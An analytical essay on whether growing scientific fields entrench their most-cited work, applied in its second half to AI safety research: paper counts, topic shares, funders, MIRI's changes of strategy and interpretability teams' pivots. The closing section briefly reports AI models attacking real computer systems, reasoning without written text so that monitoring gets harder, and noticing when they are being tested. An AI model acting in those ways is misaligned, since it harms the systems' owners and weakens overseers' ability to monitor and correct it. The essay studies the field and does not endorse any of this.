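Chance could explain the changes in the first three rows, but not those in the last three. The additional papers dealt with central topics in the subfield but mostly cited work from outside it. Many of their authors came from other fields, and competitors already in the subfield did not take over.

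The dead scientists rarely controlled funding or journals directly. Fewer than 1% were sitting on a review panel of the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of biomedical research. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin conclude that outsiders were mostly reluctant to challenge a famous scientist. They also found suggestive evidence that fewer outsiders entered the field when the scientist's collaborators held positions of influence or formed a close-knit group.

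This is strong evidence that individual scientists can hold back new work, but it gives some reason to doubt that a canon does so by itself. A scientist's papers remain after the scientist dies, so if the papers had been the main barrier, the death should have made little difference. The subfields had also accumulated an average of only 76 papers by the time of the death, so new work can struggle even when there isn't too much to read.

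### Aging and retirement

Cui, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aging and the narrowing of scientific innovation* that an aging scientific workforce could slow the renewal of whole fields if established scientists hold back new ideas. Evans, who co-wrote the study of field size, is also a co-author of this paper. Steimer (2026) reports in *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* that the team followed 12.5 million scientists who published at least three papers between 1960 and 2020. As these scientists' careers advanced, they combined earlier ideas in more unusual ways, but their papers became less disruptive. The average age of their references rose by about one month for each year of their career.

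Cui and colleagues also found a decline among 64,385 scientists whose careers lasted at least 40 years. The biomedical engineer Park Jonghwa suggests in Asia Business Daily's *Why Do Older Scientists Become More Conservative?* that the decline might happen because the most disruptive researchers leave academia early, but early departures can't explain a decline within this group.

A harder problem is that a scientist's age and the year of publication rise together. Someone who started in 1965 published their first papers when reference lists were shorter and databases were less complete, and both raise disruption scores. Unless the comparison fully adjusts for publication year, some of the effect of these changes will look like an effect of aging.

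A change in retirement rules offers a better test because it did not depend on scientists' choices. Until 1994, US universities could require professors to retire at 70. Cui and colleagues compared the references of American and British scientists before and after the rule ended, and concluded that the change caused Americans to cite older work.

Larrègue and Gingras point out that the estimated difference was statistically significant only in 1998 and 1999, when it was about 0.3 years. They also compared the two countries over a longer period and found that references had been getting older in both well before 1994, with no visible break afterwards. In Web of Science, the average age of references from 1995 to 2024 was 10.0 years for the United States and 9.9 for the United Kingdom.

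The estimate is also large for such a small change in the workforce. If references age by one month per career year, a shift of 0.3 years would require scientists to be, on average, 3.6 years further into their careers. Even if nobody had entered or left American science between 1994 and 1999, that average would have risen by only five years. Allowing some professors to stay past 70 could hardly have produced most of the shift directly. Cui and colleagues argue that senior scientists also lead their younger colleagues to cite older work, which would add to the effect, but this influence would have to be very strong to explain the estimate.

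The study's comparison of countries is weaker still. Cui and colleagues report that countries with younger scientists, such as China and India, produce more disruptive work than the United States and the United Kingdom. But average career lengths are almost the same in Iraq (5.2 years), Nigeria (5.5) and China (5.4), so age can't explain why Iraq and Nigeria score so much higher than China.

Larrègue and Gingras found that the ten countries with the highest disruption scores averaged 2,608 authors each, compared with 40,348 for the ten with the lowest. This resembles Chu and Evans's finding that small fields are more disruptive. But chemists in Nigeria and the United States face the same worldwide literature, so overload should not make the American chemists' papers less disruptive.

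Larrègue and Gingras also note that France, Germany and Switzerland require professors to retire, yet score no higher than the United States on the disruption index. This is a fair reply to anyone who trusts the index, but it can't show that retirement rules have no effect, because the countries differ in many other ways and Larrègue and Gingras themselves reject the index.

### How reviewers treat new ideas

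Reviewers can keep new ideas from getting attention before most readers can judge them. In an experiment reported in 2016, Boudreau, Guinan, Lakhani and Riedl randomly assigned proposals in a medical grant competition to expert reviewers. The reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own area of expertise. Random assignment makes it unlikely that novel proposals scored lower just because they went to harsher reviewers.

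The experiment does not show that the reviewers were wrong. A highly novel proposal may be more likely to fail, and experts may be harsher on proposals in their own area because they notice more flaws. To settle this, a funder would have to support some low-scoring novel proposals and see how they turned out. But the reviewers were harder on work close to their own, which is evidence against the simple view that experts favor their own area.

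Peer review may also change which works authors cite. According to The Jerusalem Post, Cui and colleagues compared preprints with their published versions and found that references shifted toward older work after review. Comparing two versions of one paper removes most differences between authors. However, a reviewer who asks for an older reference may be protecting established papers or correcting an oversight. The comparison also needs to measure the age of references in both versions from the same date. Otherwise, a year's delay in publication would make every unchanged reference appear a year older.

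### AI tools

AI tools could relieve overload by reading more papers than any person can, or worsen it by helping scientists write more. Hao and colleagues (2026), whose team also includes Evans, studied 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. According to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*, scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.85 times as many citations and became research leaders 1.4 years earlier. But AI adoption was associated with a 4.63% narrower range of topics across science and 22% less engagement between scientists.

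AI probably helps careers less than the figures for individuals suggest, since productive scientists with well-funded laboratories may be the first to adopt new tools. The narrower range of topics is harder to explain by ambition alone. AI works best on problems with plenty of data, so scientists who adopt it may move toward the same well-documented questions. Still, the range of topics shrank by less than 5%, which is a small decline. As the University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise* notes, the papers span four decades, so most of them predate chatbots and the results may not apply to today's AI assistants.

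Language models may affect the canon more directly when they suggest references. Algaba and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the critique of the disruption data, removed the citations from recent machine learning papers and asked models to fill them in. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 favored highly cited papers even more than the human authors had. This bias remained after accounting for each paper's age, venue, title length and number of authors. In a larger test in 2025, the team asked GPT-4o for references for 10,000 papers from many fields and found the same bias.

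A likely reason is that these models suggested papers without searching the literature, and famous papers appear in their training data far more often than obscure ones. In the larger test, GPT-4o also chose more recent papers than the human authors did, so its suggestions would concentrate citations without necessarily keeping the oldest papers the most cited. These models are now out of date, and current assistants often search the literature first. A search can find obscure papers, but ranking the results by citations may reproduce the same preference. The tests also measured only the models' suggestions, some of which authors may reject.

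### Proposed remedies

Chu and Evans suggest rewarding scientists for fewer, deeper papers, creating a clearer hierarchy of journals, and using measures of novelty when judging work. The experiments are relevant to all three proposals, but none tested whether any of the proposals would make a large field's canon less entrenched.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, limits each author to five submissions for its 2027 edition. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video of an author explaining the work. The program committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The rules are therefore meant mainly to ensure that authors understand their papers, although they could also reduce the number of papers.

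They have not made the conference smaller. Its public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice the 800 or so in earlier editions. The number might have been higher without the limit, but a single year is not enough to tell. A limit per author does not restrain growth in the number of authors, and it affects only those who would have submitted more than five papers. Publishing authors' names could also encourage readers to rely on status, as the proposals for internet standards suggest.

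A clearer journal hierarchy could help readers rely less on famous names. In the HHMI study, an author's new status mattered about half as much in prestigious journals, presumably because readers already took publication there as a sign of quality. But a clearer hierarchy would also give more power to reviewers at the top journals, and reviewers in the grant experiment marked down highly novel work. Whether it would help new ideas depends on which effect is stronger, and neither study measured both.

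Novelty measures might counteract the reviewers' caution if a high score led them to take a second look. The disruption index can't be used this way because it needs years of later citations. Measures based on unusual combinations of topics are available immediately, but authors could raise their scores by adding an irrelevant topic. Cui and colleagues also found that older scientists' work scored higher on novelty and lower on disruption. Rewarding new combinations might therefore favor established scientists over the young ones most likely to overturn their ideas.

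Cui and colleagues propose more independent funding and leadership roles for early-career scientists, and want policymakers to consider how retirement rules affect the age of a field's scientists. The study of scientists' deaths supports the idea that newcomers enter a field when a leader is gone. But retirement may not have the same effect, because a retired scientist can still review papers, advise former students and criticize challengers.

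The Wikipedia trial is the best evidence that a deliberate change can redirect scientists' attention. Thompson and Hanley paid only $100 per article, and the effect on the wording of papers appeared within months. But they chose topics from textbooks and graduate courses, so the articles probably directed readers to work that specialists already knew. To test the same method as a remedy for entrenchment, researchers could summarize promising papers that few people have read, publish a random half of the summaries, and follow the papers long enough to see whether any enter the canon.

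## AI safety research: what the records of growth and turnover show

No study appears to have checked whether the same AI safety papers remain the most cited from year to year. The data would be hard to assemble. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, found that OpenAlex had no papers from Anthropic, one of the companies whose safety research is cited most. Much of the field's early work also appeared on online forums, which citation databases mostly leave out.

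Researchers have instead recorded how fast the field is growing, what it studies, who works together and how its agendas have changed. These records show how much AI safety resembles the large fields in which Chu and Evans found stable canons, but they can't replace a citation ranking.

### Counting the papers

ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences, accepted 9 AI safety papers in 2019 and 744 in 2025. In 2026, ICLR and ICML alone accepted 999. Safety papers rose from 0.3% of all accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. These figures come from using a language model to classify 55,794 papers by their titles and abstracts.

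In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) applied a similar method to 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, doubling about once a year, compared with about every 14 years for science as a whole.

| | 2020 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers, three conferences | 26 | 101 | 370 | 744 |
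| Share of accepted papers | 0.7% | 1.5% | 4.2% | 6.1% |
| Safety papers, ten conferences | 34 | 160 | 580 | 1,282 |
| Share of accepted papers | 0.5% | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% |

The shares are nearly the same in both counts, so Silva and Oduro's totals are higher mainly because they cover more conferences. Both counts used DeepSeek models and nearly the same categories, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than if their methods had been independent. Both define safety research narrowly, as work on problems such as misalignment, misuse and loss of control in highly capable systems.

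Broader definitions give very different results. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) also counted work on robustness, uncertainty and explainability as safety research. When Silva and Oduro reclassified 1,882 of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had called safety research, they kept only 27% in that category. They moved 31% to a reliability category and 32% to general machine learning. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) used an even broader definition. The largest group among its 383 papers dealt with noise and outliers in data, which few people who worry about superintelligence would call AI safety.

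The definition affects the growth rate as well as the total. Between 2022 and 2025, safety papers at the three conferences rose about 15-fold, from 48 to 744. Preprints matching a keyword search rose ninefold, from 427 to 3,813. The count in *Brainrot* slightly more than tripled, from about 600. The number of conferences can't explain the gap between 48 and 600, so *Brainrot* probably used a much broader definition. Some of the growth under narrow definitions may come from researchers who already worked on reliability and have turned to language models, or have started to describe their work as safety.

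The number of people has grown more slowly than the number of papers. One estimate for 2025 is about 1,100 full-time workers, with 600 in technical research and 500 in areas such as policy and advocacy. A 2022 estimate put the total at 400. The 2025 estimate covers only organizations known for safety work, and most of the new authors work elsewhere. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers at the three conferences had ties to a known safety organization or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available text did. The field has therefore gained many more potential readers than the staff estimates show, and dividing papers by workers would exaggerate how much more each researcher has to read.

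Most of the literature is also very new. Three quarters of the safety papers accepted at the three conferences since 2019 date from 2025 and 2026. Even with perfect citation data, researchers would have only a few years of rankings to compare, and the earliest rankings would cover so few papers that a top 50 would include all of them.

### Popular topics and influential institutions

Of the 2,328 safety papers at the three conferences, 657 (28%) are about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Another 457 are about alignment training, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend. Only 9 are about control, meaning ways to limit the damage an untrustworthy model could do.

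At the ten conferences Silva and Oduro studied, interpretability, alignment training and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) make up 72% of safety papers. Control, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risk together make up 1.3%. Silva and Oduro point out that the field publicly justifies itself by these catastrophic risks. But researchers often publish work on them as company reports or preprints, which neither count includes, so the field as a whole is probably less lopsided than its conference papers.

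The two counts differ on how the mix of topics has changed. In Silva and Oduro's data, interpretability and related work fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025. In the three-conference data, adversarial robustness (protecting models from inputs designed to fool them) was the largest topic until interpretability overtook it in 2023. Silva and Oduro class the robustness of image models as reliability research, which may explain the difference. The early percentages are also based on few papers. Silva and Oduro's 56% for 2020 represents 19 papers.

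Interpretability could keep its share of papers while replacing its most-cited work every year, so a topic's continued popularity doesn't show that its canon is entrenched. Citations are more direct evidence. Strauss and colleagues compared them across five AI companies and six US universities, using 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025. The universities took part in about twice as many of these papers as the companies, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received more citations for this work than any of the universities.

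The comparison omits the citations to a paper by Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI on training language models to follow instructions. That paper had about 13,000 citations, while MIT's papers on all kinds of generative AI had 12,276 in total and Anthropic's had 8,127. Including it would make OpenAI's lead much larger, so one missing record can greatly change a measure of concentration in a young field. However, many of the paper's citations probably come from people who build language models and have no particular interest in safety. Whether it belongs to the safety canon depends on where researchers draw the field's boundary.

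Large citation totals for a few companies also don't show that the same papers remain the most cited, because a company could lead every year with different papers. Strauss and colleagues' totals combine more than five years of work, so they can't show whether the most-cited papers changed from year to year.

Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, is acknowledged in 120 safety papers at the three conferences, while the next philanthropic funder is acknowledged in 10. But 120 is only about 5% of the papers with available text. The foundation's real share is probably higher, because researchers at an organization it supports may not mention it. Still, a single foundation is unlikely to determine the topics of most safety papers.

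### The split between safety and ethics

AI ethics, which studies harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, is the field closest to AI safety. If the two communities rarely work together, each could develop its own canon and overlook useful ideas from the other.

Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics from 2020 to 2025 and mapped which authors had written papers together. They found that 83.1% of these co-authorship links joined authors from the same camp. The links don't show whether safety researchers read or cite ethics papers. Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship as a more direct sign of collaboration than citations.

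Roytburg and Miller assigned authors to safety or ethics by the keywords in their papers, but 51% of the authors in the network had used keywords from both fields, so the 83.1% figure overstates how distinct the two groups are. Chains of co-authors are better evidence for a divide. Only 16.9% of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random.

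They also conclude that a few people connect the safety and ethics camps, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between them. But the figure was still 52.9% when the labels were shuffled. Well-connected authors lie on most of the paths between any two groups in this network, so the finding is little evidence of anything particular to safety and ethics.

Silva and Oduro's results suggest that AI ethics and AI safety also differ in content. About 78% of ethics abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 11% of safety abstracts. Nearly 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics, compared with 69% of ethics papers. Some of this difference follows from Silva and Oduro's definition of ethics as research on harms to people and groups. But the difference in methods gives authors in each field a practical reason to cite different work.

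### The early canon

The best record of the field's early canon is *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Toner and Acharya used CSET's map of science, which groups papers by their citation links. They found eight clusters related to safety, with 15,197 papers, and one more on AI risk and the future of AI.

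| Area | Papers | Most-cited works |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 6,154 | Two papers on inputs that fool image classifiers (2014 and 2015) |
| Interpretability | 5,004 | A paper on visualizing image-recognition networks (2014) |
| Reward learning | 4,039 | A survey of robots that learn from demonstrations (2009) and two papers on inferring goals from behavior (2000 and 2004) |
| AI risk and futures | 1,268 | Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), followed by *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) |

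In interpretability, the most-cited paper had more than twice as many citations as the next. In robustness, the largest cluster made up 72% of the area's papers and dealt almost entirely with inputs designed to fool a model. Toner and Acharya suggest that this topic's prestige may have drawn attention away from related problems, which is the kind of harm Chu and Evans fear.

The clusters are weak evidence of entrenchment for two reasons. They describe citations at a single time, so they can't show whether the top papers were becoming more or less dominant. CSET also grouped papers by what they cite, so shared references helped to create the clusters. Any cluster made this way will tend to have well-known papers at its center.

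Most of these works are about image recognition or robots, while recent safety research is mainly about language models, so a ranking of today's safety papers would probably look quite different. But narrower definitions of safety research now exclude much of the older work, so the canon could seem to have changed even if researchers in image recognition and robotics still cite the same papers.

### Have the early agendas given way?

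A timeline covers 323 documented events from 2005 to June 2026, including new organizations, publications and grants. Work on foundations and strategy, such as mathematical theories of idealized agents and philosophical writing on the long-term future, fell from 67% of events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, while technical safety work rose to about 60%.

This apparent rapid turnover may be partly due to uneven coverage. The timeline includes a warning that its counts depend on what its author collected, and the author covered recent years in much more detail. The 67% in the first period is also only 6 of 9 events, while the 6% in the last period is about 5 of 82 events other than grants. Since the last period is much shorter, recorded events in foundations and strategy became more frequent even though their share fell sharply.

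Silva and Oduro's data show the same pattern in agent foundations, the mathematical branch of this early work, which fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. Those percentages correspond to 6 papers in 2020 and about 8 in 2025, although Silva and Oduro say the topic almost disappeared. Newcomers chose other topics, and the small group working on agent foundations stayed about the same size. Some institutions did leave the topic. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford closed in 2024, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute turned from technical research to communications and policy.

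Reward modeling, another early agenda, nearly disappeared from the timeline because it succeeded. It trains a system to predict which outputs people prefer. Its last event on the timeline is from 2017, after which developers adopted it as part of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots. Preprints on this and similar methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. An agenda can therefore appear to have faded in a count of events when its methods have become common knowledge.

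Together, these records are good evidence that the early philosophical agendas did not stay dominant as the field grew. They are much weaker evidence about the newer technical agendas, which have had only a few years to become entrenched or be replaced. An agenda can also change while its founding papers stay at the top of the ranking, because authors keep citing them in their introductions.

### AI research as a precedent

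AI research as a whole has already grown very fast, so it is the nearest precedent for AI safety research. Studies of its disruptiveness have had mixed results. In their inventory, Wu and colleagues report that Tang and colleagues found disruptiveness rising in AI papers after 2014, while Cao and Cai found it falling in AI patents.

Park and colleagues describe what appears to be Tang and colleagues' study as covering 646,100 papers from 1950 to 2019. Average disruptiveness fell until 2014, then rose as deep learning became dominant. If this is right, a large and growing field replaced many of its established papers in a few years, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that size prevents such changes. However, the study used the Microsoft Academic Graph, whose missing references can raise disruptiveness scores, and the newest papers had little time to gather citations.

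Cao and Cai examined US patents from 1976 to 2020 and found a decline over the last two decades in nearly all areas of AI. The lack of citations to pre-1976 patents affects those decades less than the 1980s. But patents based on deep learning would have been recent in 2020, so the data may end too early to show a rise like the one in papers.

A third result comes from a study, described by Park and colleagues, of 665,000 papers by AI researchers from 1961 to 2023. It found that papers became less disruptive over time. The study measured disruption from the meaning of the texts, which avoids the problem of missing references, but growth in the number of texts can distort such measures too.

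Researchers' moves into companies may also contribute. Wu and colleagues list a study of 143,000 AI researchers by Jurowetzki and colleagues, which found that researchers' work became less disruptive after they moved from universities to industry. This could matter for AI safety, where companies receive many of the citations. But scientists' disruption scores tend to fall over their careers, so those who moved need to be compared with similar researchers who stayed at universities.

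### What growth alone would predict

Chu and Evans's estimates allow a rough projection. With their controls, the correlation between one year's top-50 ranking and the next rises by 0.09 for every tenfold increase in field size:

$$\text{change in rank correlation} = 0.09 \times \log_{10}\left(\frac{\text{new size}}{\text{old size}}\right)$$

If AI safety grew from 1,000 papers a year to 10,000, the correlation would therefore rise by 0.09, from the 0.25 or so that Chu and Evans predict for a field with 1,000 papers a year to about 0.34. Even then, one year's ranking would be a poor guide to the next. At the pace in Silva and Oduro's data, this growth would take a little over three years, and the general trend over time would add only about 0.02 more to the correlation in that period.

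The answer depends heavily on what counts as the field. Chu and Evans used Web of Science subjects, and AI safety is not one of them. The same 9,000 additional safety papers could be counted as part of a larger field whose other research stays constant. That field could be Silva and Oduro's ten conferences, which accepted about 20,000 papers in 2025, or AI research as a whole. Toner and Acharya's clusters imply that safety made up about 0.8% of AI papers, so 1,000 safety papers would correspond to about 125,000 AI papers.

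| Field | Papers a year before | Papers a year after | Change in rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety alone | 1,000 | 10,000 | +0.09 |
| Ten AI conferences | 20,000 | 29,000 | +0.015 |
| All AI research | 125,000 | 134,000 | +0.003 |

The effect of growth almost vanishes in the largest field, but this is not entirely reassuring. Chu and Evans predict a correlation of 0.74 for a field with 100,000 papers a year. If AI safety researchers share a canon with the rest of AI, the top papers in that canon may already be firmly established, and further growth in safety research would have little effect on their position.

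Silva and Oduro found that 97% of safety papers appear at general machine learning and language conferences. This suggests that safety papers share many readers with the rest of AI, which supports treating all of AI as the field. But the most-cited papers in AI are likely to be widely used methods, and a stable ranking of those would show little about whether researchers are neglecting new approaches to safety. The narrow boundary, which includes only safety research, fits that concern better, though it is less like the broad subjects used for the estimate.

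The projection is also uncertain for reasons unrelated to the boundary. Chance alone could produce the whole 0.09. The estimate comes from data that end in 2014, and most fields in those data took decades to grow tenfold. In a field that grows tenfold in three years, new papers might crowd each other out more than the estimate implies, or there might be too little time for any paper to become established.

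## AI safety research: arguments over whether early agendas will harden

AI safety researchers have argued for years about whether the field's early agendas will outlast their usefulness. They rely mostly on their experience of recruitment, funding and publishing in the field, because nobody has the citation data. Most of the mechanisms they describe would work in a small field as well as a large one, and growth may weaken some of them.

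### Why newcomers join existing agendas

The first people in a field have to invent their own research agendas, but later arrivals can join existing ones. In a forum debate held when about 150 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, one participant said that new research groups were multiplying but had almost no new agendas. By this participant's count, nearly all the agendas on a recent list were at least five years old. But the participant counted research on getting models to reveal what they know as a version of an older agenda on supervising AI. Counting the two separately would have shown more turnover.

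The same participant expected growth to reduce exploration, because large groups reward conformity. This is close to Chu and Evans's argument, but the participant's evidence came from large companies, the construction industry and governments' responses to the pandemic. Another participant replied that more researchers should produce more agendas, which would raise the odds that one of them is right. New agendas have appeared as the field has grown. Control became a formal agenda by 2023, and research on models that scientists deliberately train to misbehave emerged in 2024.

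John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) argues that most of the field ends up working on easy problems, whether or not they matter, and its explanation doesn't depend on crowding. Researchers who take on a hard problem often make no progress for months, then leave or lose funding. Those who pick an easier problem have results to show, so funders renew their grants.

Suppose 100 newcomers split evenly between a hard problem and an easy one, and that in each funding round 10% of those on the hard problem and 60% of those on the easy one stay. After two rounds, an average of 0.5 remain on the hard problem and 18 on the easy one, so the hard problem's share has fallen from 50% to about 3%. With 10,000 newcomers the share would be the same, but 50 people would remain on the hard problem, enough for a small conference. Growth doesn't cause this kind of narrowing, and it may help a neglected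 agenda survive.

Wentworth's argument is also about easy agendas, not early ones. Agent foundations was early but hard, and its share of safety papers fell sharply. A later reviewer of the post replied that much of what Wentworth complains about is sensible prioritization, since researchers should prefer problems they can make progress on. Wentworth accepts that the easy problems could be the right ones but mostly assumes they are not. Wentworth therefore explains how a field could narrow, but does not show that AI safety has narrowed to the wrong problems.

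### Mentors and reading lists

Training programs could preserve agendas more directly. The best known, MATS, pairs early-career researchers with mentors. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and it is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard.

If 60% of mentors work on interpretability and every trainee adopts the mentor's topic, 60% of trainees will work on interpretability, whether the field has 100 members or 10,000. Mentoring alone would therefore keep an agenda's share steady. Growth could still affect that share through admissions, because mentors with many more applicants can choose those who already share their interests. There seem to be no data on whether mentors do this.

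Students also influence what their advisers study. The language researchers Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that student demand for advisers had pushed some academics into mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer a model's internal workings. A popular agenda can therefore draw in established researchers from outside the field as well as newcomers.

Reading lists determine what newcomers regard as basic. *Transformer* reports that many prominent researchers credit Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings with drawing them into the field. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which developed agent foundations. But people can know a text well without accepting it. Nine of the 17 experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* in 2023 and early 2024 were concerned about the field's reliance on theoretical arguments like those of Yudkowsky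 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Nobody from MIRI took part, so the interviews probably overstate how common this criticism is.

Newcomers to a small field can learn from its founders directly as well as from reading lists. As the field grows, more newcomers have to rely on courses. Researchers could measure this mechanism fairly easily by checking how many of a course's readings are kept from one year to the next.

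### Ideas that may already be locked in

Some forum participants think a few early ideas are already locked in. They define lock-in as a choice that a small group could have made differently and whose effects last for decades. One of their examples is updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before learning its circumstances. Another is the idea that every possible mathematical structure physically exists. In their view, both ideas could easily have remained obscure if different people had founded the field.

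One participant imagined the field starting instead with Bostrom, the computer scientist Stuart Russell or ordinary machine learning researchers. Agent foundations might then never have existed, and researchers might have paid less attention to utility functions, which assign a number to how much an agent values each outcome. The participant also suggested that potential critics defer to MIRI on its more technical ideas because they fear looking ignorant.

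This account of how chance shaped the field's early ideas is plausible, but lock-in would also require those ideas to persist despite good objections, and the discussion contains little evidence that they have. The same participant was not very worried, because few people fully understand or debate these ideas. The participant also observed that newcomers from other backgrounds had already given some of the founders' assumptions less weight. If that is right, the field's growth has weakened the influence of its early ideas.

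### Funders and laboratories

A small group of donors pays for much of the field's nonprofit research and training. These donors have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Transformer reports that the largest donor, Coefficient Giving, has committed more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.

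Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability misguided, and attributes it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. The evidence for the grantmakers' role is weak. The timeline of the field lists only about $1 million in grants specifically for interpretability, although it leaves out company budgets, and general grants may also have funded interpretability work. Anthropic's spending and reputation seem a more likely influence.

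Donors would have more power in a small field, where one donor's rejection could end an agenda. Growth has brought in other funders, including several governments. The power of laboratories depends more on the cost of AI than on the number of safety papers, because only a few companies can train the most advanced models or study them without restrictions.

Companies also decide what their researchers may publish. A former OpenAI employee told the publication Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to get approved. This is one anonymous account of one company. If these practices are typical, they would keep inconvenient findings out of the literature, which is a different problem from established papers continuing to hold the field's attention.

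### Publishing on the field's own forums

Much safety research first appears on LessWrong, an online forum, or on its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. To join the latter, authors must earn existing members' trust, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote in 2023 that safety researchers outside universities gave three main reasons for avoiding academic venues: they were too busy, they did not know how to write machine learning papers, and they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

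Eight of the 17 experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* called the field too insular, and two of the eight wanted more contact with academia. It also notes that forum posts usually receive less peer review, which lowers their average quality. Language researchers have complained that interpretability trainees rediscover existing methods because they rarely engage with academic venues. This is a real problem, but a different one from protecting an early agenda from criticism.

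A paper that Transformer cites makes a stronger case by comparing research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with the ape language research of half a century ago. It warns that a small group of researchers who often write together and already expect dangerous AI may read too much into a model's behavior. Outside reviewers could catch such mistakes more easily than colleagues who share those expectations.

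But forums allow quick, blunt criticism. One reviewer of Wentworth's post called it unhelpful overall and disputed its facts. This mechanism is also strongest in a small field, where everyone knows everyone else. Machine learning conferences now accept hundreds of safety papers a year, so a growing part of the field faces outside review.

### A field without a paradigm

Researchers often call AI safety pre-paradigmatic, meaning that they have not agreed on which problems are central or on what would count as solving them. Such a field may not yet have a canon to harden. The experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* were divided over the story in which misaligned AI takes control, with seven of them accepting some version of it and two rejecting it.

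Early papers can become entrenched within parts of a field even when the field as a whole disagrees. Interpretability researchers could keep citing one set of founding papers while people who work on evaluations cite another. A lack of shared standards can even protect an old agenda, because researchers have no agreed test that could show it has failed. Wentworth once hoped that the field would form a paradigm and make faster progress, but now considers that hope "basically dead" because most of the attention has gone to easy problems.

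New AI systems may do more than critics to disrupt old agendas. The safety researcher Daniel Filan recalled in the interviews that many people once expected the first general AI to resemble AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, but now expect it to resemble a language model. Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, defended MIRI's early theoretical work, arguing that researchers then had no capable general-purpose models to experiment on. Now that they do, he thinks the best work is empirical.

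Physicists have never studied a subject that changes as quickly as AI systems do. Still, researchers can fit a new system into an old agenda, as the forum participant did when counting agendas. Newcomers from outside the founding organizations may do the same if they take their problems from well-known papers.

### When leading groups change direction

MIRI has repeatedly abandoned its own plans. MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* gives this history:

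| Period | Main focus |
|---|---|
| From 2000 | Building smarter-than-human AI as soon as possible |
| From about 2003 | The alignment problem |
| About 2006–2012 | Building communities concerned with existential risk |
| From 2013 | Agent foundations |
| 2017–2020 | New research with more engineering |
| 2021–2022 | Looking for more promising plans |
| From 2023 | Policy and public communication |

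MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) attributes the latest change to growing pessimism about solving alignment in time and more hope for international agreements to halt frontier AI. An organization that gives up its founding agenda is good evidence that founders do not always defend their early work.

MIRI changed its activities more than its assumptions. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* still predicts that misaligned AI will destroy humanity unless governments shut down frontier development. In a comment on the strategy update, one reader argued that only 10 to 20 people had ever formed original approaches to alignment, and that many of them shared the same basic concepts. The reader compared them to nineteenth-century physicists who spent decades searching for the ether because they assumed absolute rest existed. On this view, MIRI should have questioned its concepts before concluding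 that the problem was too hard to solve in time.

The comparison shows that a group can share a mistake, but it doesn't show that MIRI has made one. MIRI has also abandoned a basic assumption before. It began by trying to speed up AI because its founders expected greater intelligence to bring greater morality, and it turned to alignment after Yudkowsky decided that this was completely wrong.

According to a comment on Wentworth's post, many people took MIRI's change of course to mean that every approach like agent foundations was doomed. If that is right, the agenda shrank partly because people deferred to its founders instead of weighing the results themselves.

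Interpretability, a major agenda, has similarly changed direction within a few years in response to new AI systems. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the past year, it has moved toward work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor from their text. Another is that models have misbehaved in ways that need investigation, including attacking real computer systems.

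Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda says that Anthropic's research on whether a model knew it was being tested influenced the change. The two changes are therefore not independent evidence that the older approach had failed. The laboratories could have had the same good reasons, or one could have influenced the other.

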